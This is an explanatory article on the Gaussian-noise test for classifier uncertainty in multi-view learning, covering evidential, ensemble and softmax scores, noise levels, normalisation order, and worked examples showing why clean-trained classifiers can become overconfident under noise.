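# Testing whether a model's uncertainty rises with input noise: how the Gaussian-noise test works and what it can show

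## What the noise test asks and the ideas it rests on

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as photographs of birds into species. Many classifiers also report an uncertainty for each answer, so that doubtful cases can go to a person. The Gaussian-noise test is a common way to check these uncertainties. Researchers train a model on ordinary data, add random numbers from a normal (Gaussian) distribution to its test inputs, increase the noise step by step, and see whether the reported uncertainty rises.

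Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Evidence Decoupling for Trusted Multi-view Learning*, ran the test on birds. Their data come from CUB, a collection of 11,788 bird images with written descriptions. They used only its first ten species, a subset whose size Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?*, give as 600 birds. Each bird reaches the classifier as two lists of numbers: 1,024 that an image network (GoogLeNet) computes from the photograph, and 300 that a text model (doc2vec) computes from the description. Liu and colleagues set aside a fifth of the birds for testing. They then added noise to one of the two lists, say the image features (they do not specify which), and left the other alone:

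x̃ = x + ηε

Here x is the clean list, ε is a list of independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and η is the noise level, which other papers write as σ. They tried η = 0.1, 1, 2 and 5. For each level they drew density curves (smoothed histograms) of the reported uncertainty, blue for the clean birds and red for the noisy birds. The uncertainty of the noisy birds shifted upwards as η grew. They concluded that this "demonstrates the ability of our method to estimate uncertainty".

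Rising uncertainty is not enough to show that the estimates are good. A score could ignore the classifier and measure only the squared distance between an input and the average training input. Noise of level σ on d features raises that distance by σ²d on average, so this score would climb steadily and pass the test, even though it does not depend on whether the classifier names the bird correctly.

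The two curves do not show how many noisy birds the classifier got wrong, so a reader cannot tell whether the uncertainty rose too much or too little. They also do not show whether it rose because the input had become ambiguous or because the input was unlike the model's training data. And a model whose uncertainty rises with Gaussian noise in a list of features may still be confident about a photograph taken in fog, or about an eleventh species.

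### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of shift

Each of the two lists is a view, or modality, which means one of several inputs that describe the same object. Views need not come from different sensors. In PIE, a set of 680 face photographs often used in this literature, the three views are sets of features computed from the same picture. The noise test is most common in trusted multi-view classification, in which models combine several views and estimate how far the result can be trusted.

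Predictive uncertainty is any number a model outputs to express how uncertain a prediction is. Researchers usually divide its sources into two kinds, as does *LUMA*, a benchmark with adjustable uncertainty (Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues, 2024). Aleatoric uncertainty remains however much training data there is, because the input does not determine the label. If two bird species differ only in breast colour and a photograph shows the bird from behind, even a million more training photographs would not help identify it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from limits in what the model has learned, and more data would reduce it. A classifier trained only on adult birds has this kind of uncertainty about a juvenile in brown plumage, and a few dozen pictures of juveniles might remove most of it.

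Noise in a photograph could plausibly raise both kinds of uncertainty, because it removes detail and makes the input less like the training data. The second effect is presumably why Liu and colleagues call their clean bird images in-distribution and their noisy ones out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning drawn from a different distribution than the training data.

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two situations that the term OOD covers. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but still belong to the known classes, so a blurred photo of an albatross should still be classified as an albatross. Under semantic shift, the inputs belong to classes the model never trained on, such as a picture of a bicycle given to the bird classifier. None of the model's classes is correct in that case, so accuracy is meaningless and we can only check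 whether uncertainty is high.

For covariate shift, Ovadia and colleagues would like predictions to become more uncertain as the shift grows, *assuming* that the shift lowers accuracy. If a model still classifies 95 of 100 noisy birds correctly, a steep rise in its uncertainty is a fault. The bird test involves covariate shift, despite its OOD label, because a noisy bird keeps its species, and even when the noise has obscured one view, the other still describes the bird. Researchers could therefore compare the model's uncertainty on noisy birds with its errors on them, which they could not do with bicycles.

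### The scores

Papers that run the noise test plot different quantities under the name of uncertainty, and these need not move together.

The oldest comes from the softmax, the function at the end of most classifiers, which turns K raw outputs into K probabilities that sum to one. The entropy of those probabilities,

H(p) = −Σ pₖ log pₖ,

is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log K, when every class has the same share. With three classes and natural logarithms the maximum is about 1.10. A simpler relative is one minus the largest probability, the definition in *Multi-view Random-set Learning* (2026). Neither number separates the two kinds of uncertainty. A fifty-fifty split may mean that the model has seen a thousand such birds and half belonged to each species, or that it has seen none.

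Ensembles offer a way to tell these cases apart. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, train several networks (five by default) on the same data from different random starting weights, then average their probabilities. Write p̄ for the average and pₘ for the probabilities from network m out of M. The usual measure of disagreement is the mutual information between the label and the choice of network:

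I = H(p̄) − (1/M) Σ H(pₘ)

If two networks both assign probabilities (0.5, 0.5) to two classes, their average has entropy 0.69, each member also has entropy 0.69, and I is zero. The predictions match and each is uncertain, which is how aleatoric uncertainty should look. If one network gives (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), the average is still (0.5, 0.5), so total entropy is still 0.69, but each member has entropy zero and I is 0.69. The training data did not determine the answer, and researchers read the disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

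Most trusted multi-view methods use a third score, which comes from evidential deep learning. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, replace the softmax with a layer whose outputs cannot be negative and read each output eₖ as the amount of evidence for class k. The evidence fixes a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of class probabilities:

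αₖ = eₖ + 1,  S = Σ αₖ,  u = K / S

The α values are the parameters of the distribution, and S is its total strength. The density curves show the uncertainty mass u. Each class receives a belief mass bₖ = eₖ / S. The belief masses and u sum to one, so u is the share of belief not assigned to any class. With no evidence, S equals K and u equals 1. The ordinary prediction is the mean of the distribution, which gives class k the probability αₖ / S.

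*Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the formulas with three cases in a three-class problem. The table shows the calculations for each case and adds the entropy of the mean probabilities.

| Evidence e | α | S | u | Mean probabilities | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (40, 1, 1) | (41, 2, 2) | 45 | 0.067 | 0.91, 0.04, 0.04 | 0.36 |
| (0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0001) | (1.0001, 1.0001, 1.0001) | 3.0003 | 0.9999 | 0.33 each | 1.10 |
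| (5, 5, 5) | (6, 6, 6) | 18 | 0.167 | 0.33 each | 1.10 |

With evidence (40, 1, 1) the model is confident by either measure, and with almost no evidence it is as uncertain as it can be. Han and colleagues describe the uncertainty for (5, 5, 5) as high, though lower than with almost no evidence. That fits the probabilities, which are equal across the classes. But u is only 0.167, much nearer to the confident case than to the one with almost no evidence, because u depends on the total evidence and not on how evenly it is spread. If noise made a network produce moderate evidence for every class at once, entropy would be at its maximum while u stayed low.

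Sensoy and colleagues call u the epistemic uncertainty of the classification. The word "evidence" invites that reading, since it suggests a count of relevant observations, but eₖ is simply the output of a network and its scale is partly arbitrary. Zhang and colleagues make this precise. Multiply every piece of evidence by a factor t, and with R as the original total the uncertainty mass becomes

u = K / (K + tR)

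For evidence of (40, 1, 1), the total R is 42 and u is 0.067. Multiplying the evidence by ten lowers u to 0.007, and dividing it by ten raises u to 0.42, while the relative support for the three classes stays the same. In a small experiment, Zhang and colleagues changed only the depth of one network and got markedly different values of u for the same input. So a u of 0.2 can mean different things in different networks, including the separate networks that handle the views of one model. A fusion rule then merges those networks' outputs into a single prediction and a single u.

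### Why researchers test indirectly

Datasets don't record the true uncertainty of each prediction, so the test adds noise instead of comparing a model's reported uncertainties with the true ones. The label on a bird photograph, for example, gives the species but not how ambiguous the photograph was or how much a particular network had failed to learn about that species. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues observe that "ground truth" uncertainties are usually not available, and Bezirganyan and colleagues point out that the exact extent of the uncertainty is unknown in both the data and the model.

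Researchers can check a model's uncertainty by pooling predictions. A single prediction is either right or wrong, but of a thousand birds that a model names with 80 percent confidence, about 800 should be named correctly. This agreement between confidence and accuracy is called calibration. The noise test instead compares the model's uncertainty about a clean image with its uncertainty about the same image with noise added. Nobody knows how uncertain a model should be about a given clean image of a bird, but it seems safe to assume that it should be more uncertain about the noisy version. The experimenter then knows which uncertainty should be higher without knowing the correct value of either. The test needs no new data or labels, and the experimenter has to increase only one number, the noise level.

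It also means that the test can at best confirm that the uncertainties fall in the expected order. Bezirganyan and colleagues built their benchmark to inject noise and measure how the uncertainty responds, but they object to Gaussian noise. In their view, it does not resemble the noise in real data and gives the experimenter little control over which kind of uncertainty is added. The expected order is only safe to assume when the noise removes information the classifier was using. Noise of level 0.1 on features that vary by several units may remove nothing useful.

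### Earlier versions of the test

Researchers have been gradually disturbing inputs and observing the effect on uncertainty for about as long as the modern literature on uncertainty in deep networks has existed. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and showed it a 1 at twelve successive angles of rotation. They passed each image through the network 100 times, randomly switching off units each time, and used the spread of the outputs as the measure of uncertainty. The predicted digit changed from 1 to 5 to 7, and the spreads for the competing digits overlapped in the middle of the sequence. Sensoy and colleagues repeated the demonstration in 2018. An ordinary softmax network classified the rotated 1 as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130, with high probability each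 time, whereas the uncertainty of their evidential network rose sharply after about 50 degrees. Both demonstrations used a single digit, so they cannot show how often the methods work.

Other researchers used images of pure noise, with no object underneath. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, included random noise among the OOD examples they gave to classifiers. Their digit classifier was on average 91 percent confident about Gaussian noise, even though the images contained no digits. Its confidence still separated digits from noise fairly well because it was usually even higher for real digits. The AUROC was 90 percent, meaning that a randomly chosen digit had higher confidence than a randomly chosen noise image nine times in ten, compared with five in ten by chance. AUROC measures only this ordering,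 so a score can rank noise correctly and still be far too high for every noise image. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) also used noise as OOD data, with 10,000 Gaussian and 10,000 uniform noise images.

The graded version of the test became established with the corruption benchmarks that Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published in 2019, of which ImageNet-C is the best known. These apply blur, noise and other damage to ordinary test photographs at several intensities. Ovadia and colleagues used 16 types of damage at five intensities each on two standard image collections. Because damaged photographs keep their labels, the researchers could measure accuracy and calibration at each intensity, and both got worse as the damage increased.

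The multi-view noise test borrows somewhat selectively from all of these ideas. Han and colleagues added Gaussian noise with σ = 10 to half of their test samples, labelled those samples out-of-distribution, as one would label pure noise, and plotted the density of u for the two groups. They also measured accuracy at several noise levels, but in a separate experiment that added noise to half of the views. Liu and colleagues plotted the density of u at several noise levels, but did not show accuracy alongside it.

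The test is still in regular use. *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification* (2026) presents density curves at several noise levels and infers from them that its method can "effectively identify noisy instances and estimate their uncertainty". The test is also used outside classification. *Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026) applies it to finding the object in a picture that a phrase describes, using black patches, typing errors and unusual rewordings as well as Gaussian noise. It disturbs the inputs only at the stage that estimates uncertainty, and the predictions still come from the clean inputs. As the disturbance grew, task performance fell and estimated uncertainty rose.

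## How noisy test sets are built

Most versions of the noise test follow the same recipe as the bird experiment. The researchers

1. train the classifier on clean data, typically 80 percent of the dataset;
2. choose which of the remaining test samples will receive noise, and in which views;
3. draw a list of standard normal random numbers ε, written N(0, I), for each chosen view;
4. form the noisy view x̃ = x + σε, with the same σ for every feature, and keep the sample's original label;
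5. run the trained classifier on the clean and noisy samples, without retraining it, and record an uncertainty for each;
6. plot one density curve for the clean samples and one for the noisy samples, then repeat with a larger σ.

The recipe doesn't specify the size of σ, the number of samples and views that receive noise, or whether to rescale the features before or after adding noise. Papers differ on all of these choices, which affect how easy the test is to pass.

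A density curve also doesn't show how many samples it is based on, because the area under it is always one. Han and colleagues tested on a fifth of each dataset and added noise to half of that. This gives about 60 noisy images for the ten bird species and 68 for the PIE faces, or one per person on average. With so few samples, another random split could noticeably change the shape of the curves.

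### Samples, views and noise levels

Han, Zhang and colleagues plotted uncertainty at only σ = 10 in their earlier work. A year later, in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion* (2022), they used σ = 1, 10 and 100 and found that uncertainty "usually" rose with the noise.

Later papers added weaker noise. *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (2024) applies σ = 0.1, 1, 5 and 10 to half of the bird test samples. At σ = 0.1 the noisy curve nearly matched the clean one, and uncertainty rose at the higher levels. *Trusted Multi-view Learning for Long-tailed Classification* (2025), which deals with training sets where some classes have far fewer examples than others, uses σ = 0.1, 1 and 10 on the PIE faces and reports the same pattern. It attributes the result to its new rule for combining views. But curves for the finished model cannot separate the rule's effect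 from that of the underlying networks, whose uncertainty might have risen under any rule.

The choice of views matters most when researchers also measure accuracy. Han and colleagues added noise to half of the views in 2021 but to only one in 2022, except on Handwritten, a set of digits with six views. There they added noise to three, because noise in one view did not reduce performance much. That is a sensible way to make a robustness experiment informative, but the small drop in performance also means that a model can lose one of the six views and still classify the digits well, in which case its uncertainty should hardly rise.

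Views also differ in how much they contribute to the classifier's accuracy. In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues removed one view at a time. On Scene15, a dataset of indoor and outdoor scenes, accuracy was 67.7 percent with all three views. It fell to 55.7 percent without the second view but only to 64.4 percent without the third. If noise makes a view useless, accuracy could therefore fall by about 12 percentage points or about 3, depending on which view the experimenter picks.

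Jung, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-view Data*, dealt with this by adding noise to half of the views, running every possible selection and averaging the results at each noise level. That meant 20 selections for Handwritten (three of six views) and two for the bird data (one of two). The average doesn't depend on which views happen to be picked, but it hides the difference between corrupting an important view and corrupting a minor one.

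Some recent tests combine noise with other problems. In *Robust Fuzzy Multi-view Learning under View Conflict*, Duan, Sun and colleagues (2026) added noise with σ = 0.5 to a random number of views in 10 percent of the test samples. They also altered some views to point to a different class from the rest of the sample. They then measured how well uncertainty separated clean samples from conflicting ones, using the false positive rate at the threshold that catches 95 percent of positives (FPR95, where lower is better). Their method scored from 0.086 on a set of fashion images to 0.573 on a set of land-use images, and three rival methods did worse on all four datasets. These scores are more informative than density curves because readers can use them to compare methods. But they cover noise and mismatched views together, so readers can't tell from them how the model responds to Gaussian noise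 alone.

Conflict differs from noise because a mismatched view can fully support the wrong class, while a noisy view may not support any particular class. *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* nevertheless calls bird samples with Gaussian noise "conflictive", while other papers call them out-of-distribution.

*Beyond Semantics* (2026), which presents a multi-view model for mental-health prediction, plots separate uncertainty densities for correct and incorrect predictions, which an ordinary plot would merge. It does this for normal test data and for two noise settings (p = 0.25 and p = 0.5). Incorrect predictions had higher uncertainty than correct ones in all three conditions, but the uncertainty of the correct ones also rose with the noise.

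The table compares the tests. Some papers appear twice because they used different noise for uncertainty and for accuracy.

| Test | Noise level | Where the noise goes | Result reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues, 2021 | σ = 10 | Half of the test samples | Density of uncertainty |
| Han and colleagues, 2021 | Several σ | Half of the views | Accuracy |
| Han and colleagues, 2022 | σ = 1, 10, 100 | Test samples | Density of uncertainty |
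| Han and colleagues, 2022 | Several σ | One view, or three of six on Handwritten | Accuracy |
| Jung and colleagues, 2022 | σ from 0.01 to 10 | Half of the views, averaged over every choice | Accuracy |
| *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*, 2024 | σ = 0.1, 1, 5, 10 | Half of the bird test samples | Density of uncertainty |
| *Dynamic Evidence Decoupling for Trusted Multi-view Learning*, 2024 | η = 0.1, 1, 2, 5 | One view of the bird test samples | Density of uncertainty |
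| *Trusted Multi-view Learning for Long-tailed Classification*, 2025 | σ = 0.1, 1, 10 | PIE test samples | Density of uncertainty |
| *A Conflict-aware Evidential Framework for Reliable Sleep Stage Classification*, 2026 | Several σ | Two multi-view datasets, including PIE | Density of uncertainty |
| *Beyond Semantics*, 2026 | p = 0.25, 0.5 | Test data | Density, split by correct and incorrect |
| Duan and colleagues, 2026 | σ = 0.5 | Random number of views in 10% of test samples, alongside mismatched views | Accuracy and FPR95 |

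All of these tests add noise after training. *Predictive Photometric Uncertainty in Gaussian Splatting for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) instead adds it to the training data, and tests a technique that builds a three-dimensional scene from photographs and renders it from new angles, rather than a classifier. (The "Gaussian" in the name refers to the blobs that make up the scene, not to noise.) The experimenters blurred or added Gaussian noise to a growing fraction of one scene's training photographs, and measured the relative increase in average uncertainty on held-out views. This increase grew steadily with the fraction of degraded photographs. A model trained this way can learn that its data are unreliable, whereas a classifier that is given noisy inputs only at test time has had no such examples to learn from.

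### What the datasets contain

Six datasets recur in these experiments. Han and colleagues used all of them in 2021, with the following views.

| Dataset | Contents | Classes | Views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 2,000 digits | 10 | Six sets of descriptors |
| CUB (subset) | 600 birds | 10 | GoogLeNet features of the image, doc2vec features of the text |
| PIE | 680 face photographs | 68 | Intensity, LBP, Gabor |
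| Caltech101 | 8,677 photographs of objects | 101 | Features from two image networks, DECAF and VGG19 |
| Scene15 | 4,485 photographs of scenes | 15 | GIST, PHOG, LBP |
| HMDB | 6,718 videos of human actions | 51 | HOG, MBH |

The abbreviations stand for standard ways to summarise a picture or video as a list of numbers. HOG counts edge directions, PHOG does so at several scales, and MBH describes the boundaries of moving regions. Gabor features measure how strongly stripes of different widths and directions appear in an image, and GIST describes its overall layout. LBP (local binary patterns) compares each pixel with its neighbours and counts how often each pattern of lighter and darker neighbours occurs.

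These sets are still standard. Zhang and colleagues tested on fourteen datasets in 2026, including Handwritten, PIE, CUB, a Scene set and a Caltech set. But papers can use different data under the same name. The version of Caltech101 in *Trusted Multi-view Learning for Long-tailed Classification* has 2,386 images in 20 classes, with six views, none of which comes from DECAF or VGG19. Adding noise of σ = 1 to "Caltech101" can therefore be a different test in different papers.

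In nearly all of these sets, researchers add the noise to summaries computed earlier and not to the pictures themselves, so it differs from sensor noise. Grain in a photograph would flip some of the comparisons behind an LBP view, which would move counts from one pattern to another without changing the total or making any count negative. Gaussian noise added directly to the counts can do both, so it can produce a list of counts that no photograph could. The intensity view of PIE comes closest to an exception because it records brightness, and random changes in brightness look like grain.

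Sensor noise would also rarely affect just one view. In five of the six datasets, all the views come from the same picture or video. A faulty camera would disturb the intensity, LBP and Gabor features of a face together, and in related ways. When an experimenter corrupts the LBP features and leaves the other two views clean, the model can rely on information that a real fault would also have corrupted. Only the bird dataset, which pairs a photograph with a written description, has views that could plausibly fail separately.

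Han and colleagues also tried their method on data with natural faults and no added Gaussian noise. The data consisted of about 87,000 samples from web pages about food, each with a picture and a text. Among the five test samples with the highest uncertainty, one had a text of meaningless characters, and others had menus and navigation links from the website in place of a description. The model misclassified all five. Five examples are too few to show how well the uncertainty works, but they illustrate what a noisy view can look like in practice. Legible but irrelevant text, such as a navigation menu, is very different from a feature vector with random numbers added.

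### How strong a given σ is

A noise level has no meaning until one knows how much the features vary on their own. Suppose a researcher has rescaled every feature to have variance 1 across the dataset. The noise is independent of the features, so the variances add up, and each noisy feature has variance 1 + σ². The share that comes from the original signal is

1 / (1 + σ²)

The noise also increases the input's norm, which is the square root of the sum of its squared features. If the d features each have mean 0 and variance 1, the norm is roughly √d for a clean input and roughly √(d(1 + σ²)) for a noisy one. The last column below is calculated for a view with 1,024 features, like the bird images.

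| σ | Share of variance from the signal | Typical norm, compared with clean | Typical norm with 1,024 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 99% | 1.005 | 32.2 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 1.12 | 35.8 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.41 | 45.3 |
| 2 | 20% | 2.24 | 71.6 |
| 5 | 3.8% | 5.10 | 163 |
| 10 | 1.0% | 10.05 | 322 |
| 100 | 0.01% | 100 | 3,200 |

At σ = 10, the noisy inputs are ten times as long as the clean ones, so a detector that measured only the norm, much like the distance score described earlier, would separate the two sets almost perfectly. It would do the same at σ = 100, and probably with much weaker noise. If the 1,024 features were independent and normally distributed, the norms of clean inputs would cluster around 32 with a standard deviation of only about 0.7. At σ = 0.5 the typical norm is 35.8, and a cut-off at 34 would classify about 99 percent of inputs correctly. Real features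 are correlated, which makes clean norms vary more and the task harder at low noise, but the gap at σ = 10 is far larger than the detector needs.

At σ = 0.1 the typical norm is 32.2 instead of 32.0, so the norm detector's two curves would nearly overlap, as the uncertainty curves do in *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning*. A good uncertainty estimate should also barely change, because 99 percent of the variance is still signal, so we can't use the overlap to distinguish a good uncertainty estimate from a norm detector.

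The share of variance is an imperfect guide to how much the classifier has lost, because a classifier can combine many weak clues. Imagine two bird species that differ by 0.2 on average in each of 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 1 within a species. A single feature is almost useless for telling the species apart. The best possible classifier adds up all of them, and its error rate is

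Φ(−0.1 √1024 / √(1 + σ²)) = Φ(−3.2 / √(1 + σ²))

where Φ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a certain value. On clean inputs it gets fewer than one bird in a thousand wrong. At σ = 1, when half of the variance is noise, it still gets only about 1.2 percent wrong. The error rate reaches 26 percent at σ = 5 and 38 percent at σ = 10, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

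A classifier trained on clean data will usually do worse than this ideal, and correlated features offer fewer independent clues. But noise can be very easy to detect at levels far too low to make the species hard to recognise. In this example, the norm is 41 percent higher at σ = 1, which makes the noisy inputs trivial to detect, while the best classifier should be only slightly less sure of the species.

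### Normalising before or after the noise

The calculation above assumes that the features have variance 1 before noise is added, but raw features often don't. If a feature has standard deviation s, the signal's share becomes s² / (s² + σ²). A brightness value with a standard deviation of 50 would still be 96 percent signal at σ = 10, while a histogram entry with a standard deviation of 0.01 would be only 1 percent signal at σ = 0.1. The same σ could therefore leave one view of a face intact and destroy another.

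Jung and colleagues found that the ranges of the raw views vary significantly, so they normalised each view before adding noise, to give the noise the same impact on every view. They report that Han and colleagues, in 2021, added noise to the raw features and then normalised the result.

Whether the order matters depends on where the scale comes from. If a researcher divides by the standard deviation of the clean training data, then

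(x + σε) / s = x/s + (σ/s)ε

which is the same as normalising first and adding noise of level σ/s. Extreme noise stays extreme. But if the researcher computes the scale from the noisy data, normalising squeezes the noise back into the usual range. Take features that had variance 1 to begin with and divide them by their new standard deviation, √(1 + σ²). Their variance is 1 again and the norm returns to about √d. At σ = 10 the signal has shrunk to a tenth of its former size and noise makes up nearly all of the rest. The input carries no more information than before the rescaling, but it is no longer unusually large, and the norm detector stops working.

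Third, the researcher may mix clean and noisy samples in one test set and rescale them together. If the clean features have a variance of 1 and half of the samples receive noise with σ = 10, the variance over the whole set is (1 + 101)/2 = 51. Dividing the features by its square root gives the noisy ones a standard deviation of 1.41 and the clean ones 0.14. The clean inputs would then also differ from the training data, so the clean density curve would no longer show ordinary test performance.

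Jung and colleagues measured the accuracy of six methods, both with noise added before normalisation and with noise added after it. The next table shows three of them: the evidential model that Han and colleagues published in 2021; a late-fusion ensemble, which trains one network for each view and averages their probabilities; and the multi-view Gaussian process that Jung and colleagues proposed, which bases its predictions on how similar an input is to the training data. The figures for noise before normalisation come from the appendix to *Uncertainty Estimation for Multi-view Data*. All figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over noise levels and choices of views.

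| Dataset | Evidential model: normalise first | Evidential model: noise first | Late-fusion ensemble: normalise first | Late-fusion ensemble: noise first | Gaussian process: normalise first | Gaussian process: noise first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 82.44 | 96.30 | 95.63 | 97.69 | 97.66 | 97.19 |
| CUB | 74.19 | 79.01 | 76.16 | 70.99 | 85.48 | 82.85 |
| PIE | 62.18 | 80.30 | 67.69 | 68.04 | 90.97 | 90.15 |
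| Caltech101 | 71.77 | 87.74 | 81.85 | 92.14 | 92.68 | 92.65 |
| Scene15 | 42.52 | 61.92 | 50.13 | 58.90 | 65.74 | 64.29 |
| HMDB | 36.61 | 47.68 | 43.01 | 57.10 | 67.02 | 51.11 |

The evidential model does better on all six datasets when the noise comes first. On Handwritten it rises from 82.44 to 96.30 percent, close to the 98.10 percent Jung and colleagues measured without noise. The Gaussian process does slightly worse on five datasets and much worse on HMDB, where it loses 16 percentage points.

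These changes are large enough to alter the ranking of the methods. When the data are normalised before noise is added, the Gaussian process performs best on every dataset. When noise is added first, the late-fusion ensemble outperforms it on Handwritten and HMDB. The evidential model does worse than the ensemble on all six datasets in the first setting, but better on CUB, PIE and Scene15 in the second. Whether evidential fusion appears to cope with noise better than simple averaging can therefore depend on a preprocessing step that many papers do not describe.

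The two sets of figures also differ in their noise levels. σ runs from 0.01 to 10 when normalisation comes first and from 0.01 to 10,000 when noise comes first, so the differences between the columns are not due to the order alone. Stronger noise should lower accuracy if nothing else changes, so the evidential model's gains are more striking and suggest that normalising afterwards reduced the effect of the extreme levels. But noise of 0.01 or 0.1 may be negligible next to raw features with a wide range, and averaging over such levels would raise the score. The published averages do not separate these two explanations.

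The σ = 10 in the original uncertainty plots is ambiguous in the same way. If Han and colleagues prepared those samples in the order that Jung and colleagues describe, the signal's share of the variance depended on the raw scale of each feature and was not necessarily 1 percent. It could have been close to 100 percent in one view and close to zero in another.

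## Why a single model's uncertainty rises or falls when noise is added

The noise test is based on the assumption that noise should raise uncertainty. This follows from information theory for an ideal predictor, but it isn't guaranteed for a classifier trained on clean data. As the noise gets stronger, such a classifier's uncertainty may rise, fall, or rise and then fall.

### What an ideal predictor would do

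Write Y for the label and X for the clean input. The conditional entropy H(Y | X) is the average uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who has seen X and uses it as well as possible. If the noise is independent of the label, then

H(Y | X + σε) ≥ H(Y | X)

Anyone who has the clean input can add random noise to it, so anything that can be worked out from the noisy input can also be worked out from the clean one. The same reasoning applies when the noise increases. Because variances add, noise of level 2 is equivalent to noise of level 1 plus independent noise of level √3, so the entropy cannot fall as σ grows. The argument also holds when there is a second, clean view, although the increase may be tiny if that view alone determines the label.

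The inequality holds only on average. If noise happens to make an ambiguous bird look more like an albatross, an ideal predictor becomes more certain. The inequality also allows for no change, when the noise affects only features unrelated to the species. Most importantly, it describes a predictor that has the right probabilities for noisy inputs, which requires knowing how strong the noise is. A classifier trained on clean inputs has learned the probabilities for those inputs and applies them to noisy ones too.

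### A worked example with two classes

Suppose that two classes are equally common and that the classifier sees a single feature. In class A the feature follows a normal distribution around +1, in class B around −1, both with standard deviation 1. The ratio of the two densities at x is e^(2x), so by Bayes' rule the probability of class A is

P(A | x) = sigmoid(2x), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

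A flexible enough classifier with plenty of clean training data will learn this rule. Now add noise of level σ to the test inputs. The feature keeps its two centres, but its variance becomes 1 + σ², and the same calculation gives

P(A | x) = sigmoid(2x / (1 + σ²))

Both rules choose A when x is positive, so they make the same mistakes. Their accuracy is Φ(1/√(1 + σ²)), where Φ is again the normal distribution function. They differ only in confidence. For a noisy value of 6 at σ = 3, the clean-trained rule gives class A a probability of 0.99999, while the rule that takes the noise into account gives it 0.77. The table shows each rule's average confidence, which is the average of the larger of its two probabilities.

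| σ | Accuracy of both rules | Mean confidence, clean-trained rule | Mean confidence, noise-aware rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 3 | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.54 |

The clean-trained rule becomes more confident as it becomes less accurate. Its mean entropy falls from 0.36 to 0.06 between σ = 0 and σ = 10, when it should have risen to 0.69, almost the maximum for two classes. On clean data, a value far from zero is strong evidence about the class. Noise produces many such values that carry little information about the class, but the rule is just as confident in them.

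A noise test would catch this failure, since the density curve would move the wrong way. But a rule of the same kind can also pass the test. For example, the two bird species described earlier differ by 0.2 on average in each of 1,024 independent features. The best rule for clean birds computes the log-odds 0.2 Σxⱼ, with each feature measured from the midpoint between the species. On clean birds, these log-odds average about 20.5 in favour of the correct species, with a standard deviation of 6.4. Noise does not change the average, but it multiplies the standard deviation by √(1 + σ²).

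| σ | Error rate | Mean uncertainty (one minus the larger probability) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 1.2% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 16% | 1.6% |
| 5 | 27% | 1.4% |
| 10 | 38% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 49% | 0.09% |

The uncertainty rises more than twentyfold and then falls almost to its starting value. The rule gives high uncertainty only to birds close to the boundary between the species. Moderate noise moves some birds from safely on one side to near the boundary, whereas strong noise scatters them far from it on both sides. In the example with one feature, many clean inputs were already near the boundary, so only the scattering mattered. The noise levels used in published tests include both of the following sets. With σ = 0.1, 1 and 10, an experimenter would see a steady rise and might conclude that the model handles noise well. With σ = 1, 10 and 100, the same model's uncertainty would rise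 and then fall.

### ReLU networks far from the training data

Deep networks are more complicated than these rules, but many behave similarly far from their training data. Their most common building block is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which computes max(0, z), keeping positive values and replacing negative ones with zero. A network made of ReLUs and linear layers divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within each region, every raw output (called a logit) is a linear function of the input.

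In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved that multiplying almost any input by an ever larger factor α makes the softmax probability of one class tend to 1. The input moves along a straight line through the network's linear regions. Because the regions are convex, the line can't re-enter one it has left, and because there are finitely many, the input eventually stays in one. From then on, the logits change linearly with α, at different rates for different classes, and the class with the highest rate is the one whose probability tends to 1. The result requires that no two classes have exactly the same linear coefficients in a region. Hein and his co-authors consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would break this condition.

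The same argument applies to the noise test. If we fix the random draw ε and increase σ, the noisy input x + σε also moves along a straight line, so the classifier's softmax confidence tends to 1 for almost every draw. A softmax classifier of this type will therefore fail the test when the noise is strong enough, even if it passes at every level the experimenter tried.

Hein and colleagues measured how much images of uniform random noise had to be scaled up before a network was 99.9 percent confident. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST digits, 8.1 and 9.9 for networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 10 and 100 classes), and 28.1 for one trained on SVHN (photographed house numbers). These factors are not directly comparable with σ, because the scaling starts from a noise image rather than a clean one. Still, noise with σ = 10 makes normalised features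 about ten times as long, so most of these factors are within the range of published tests.

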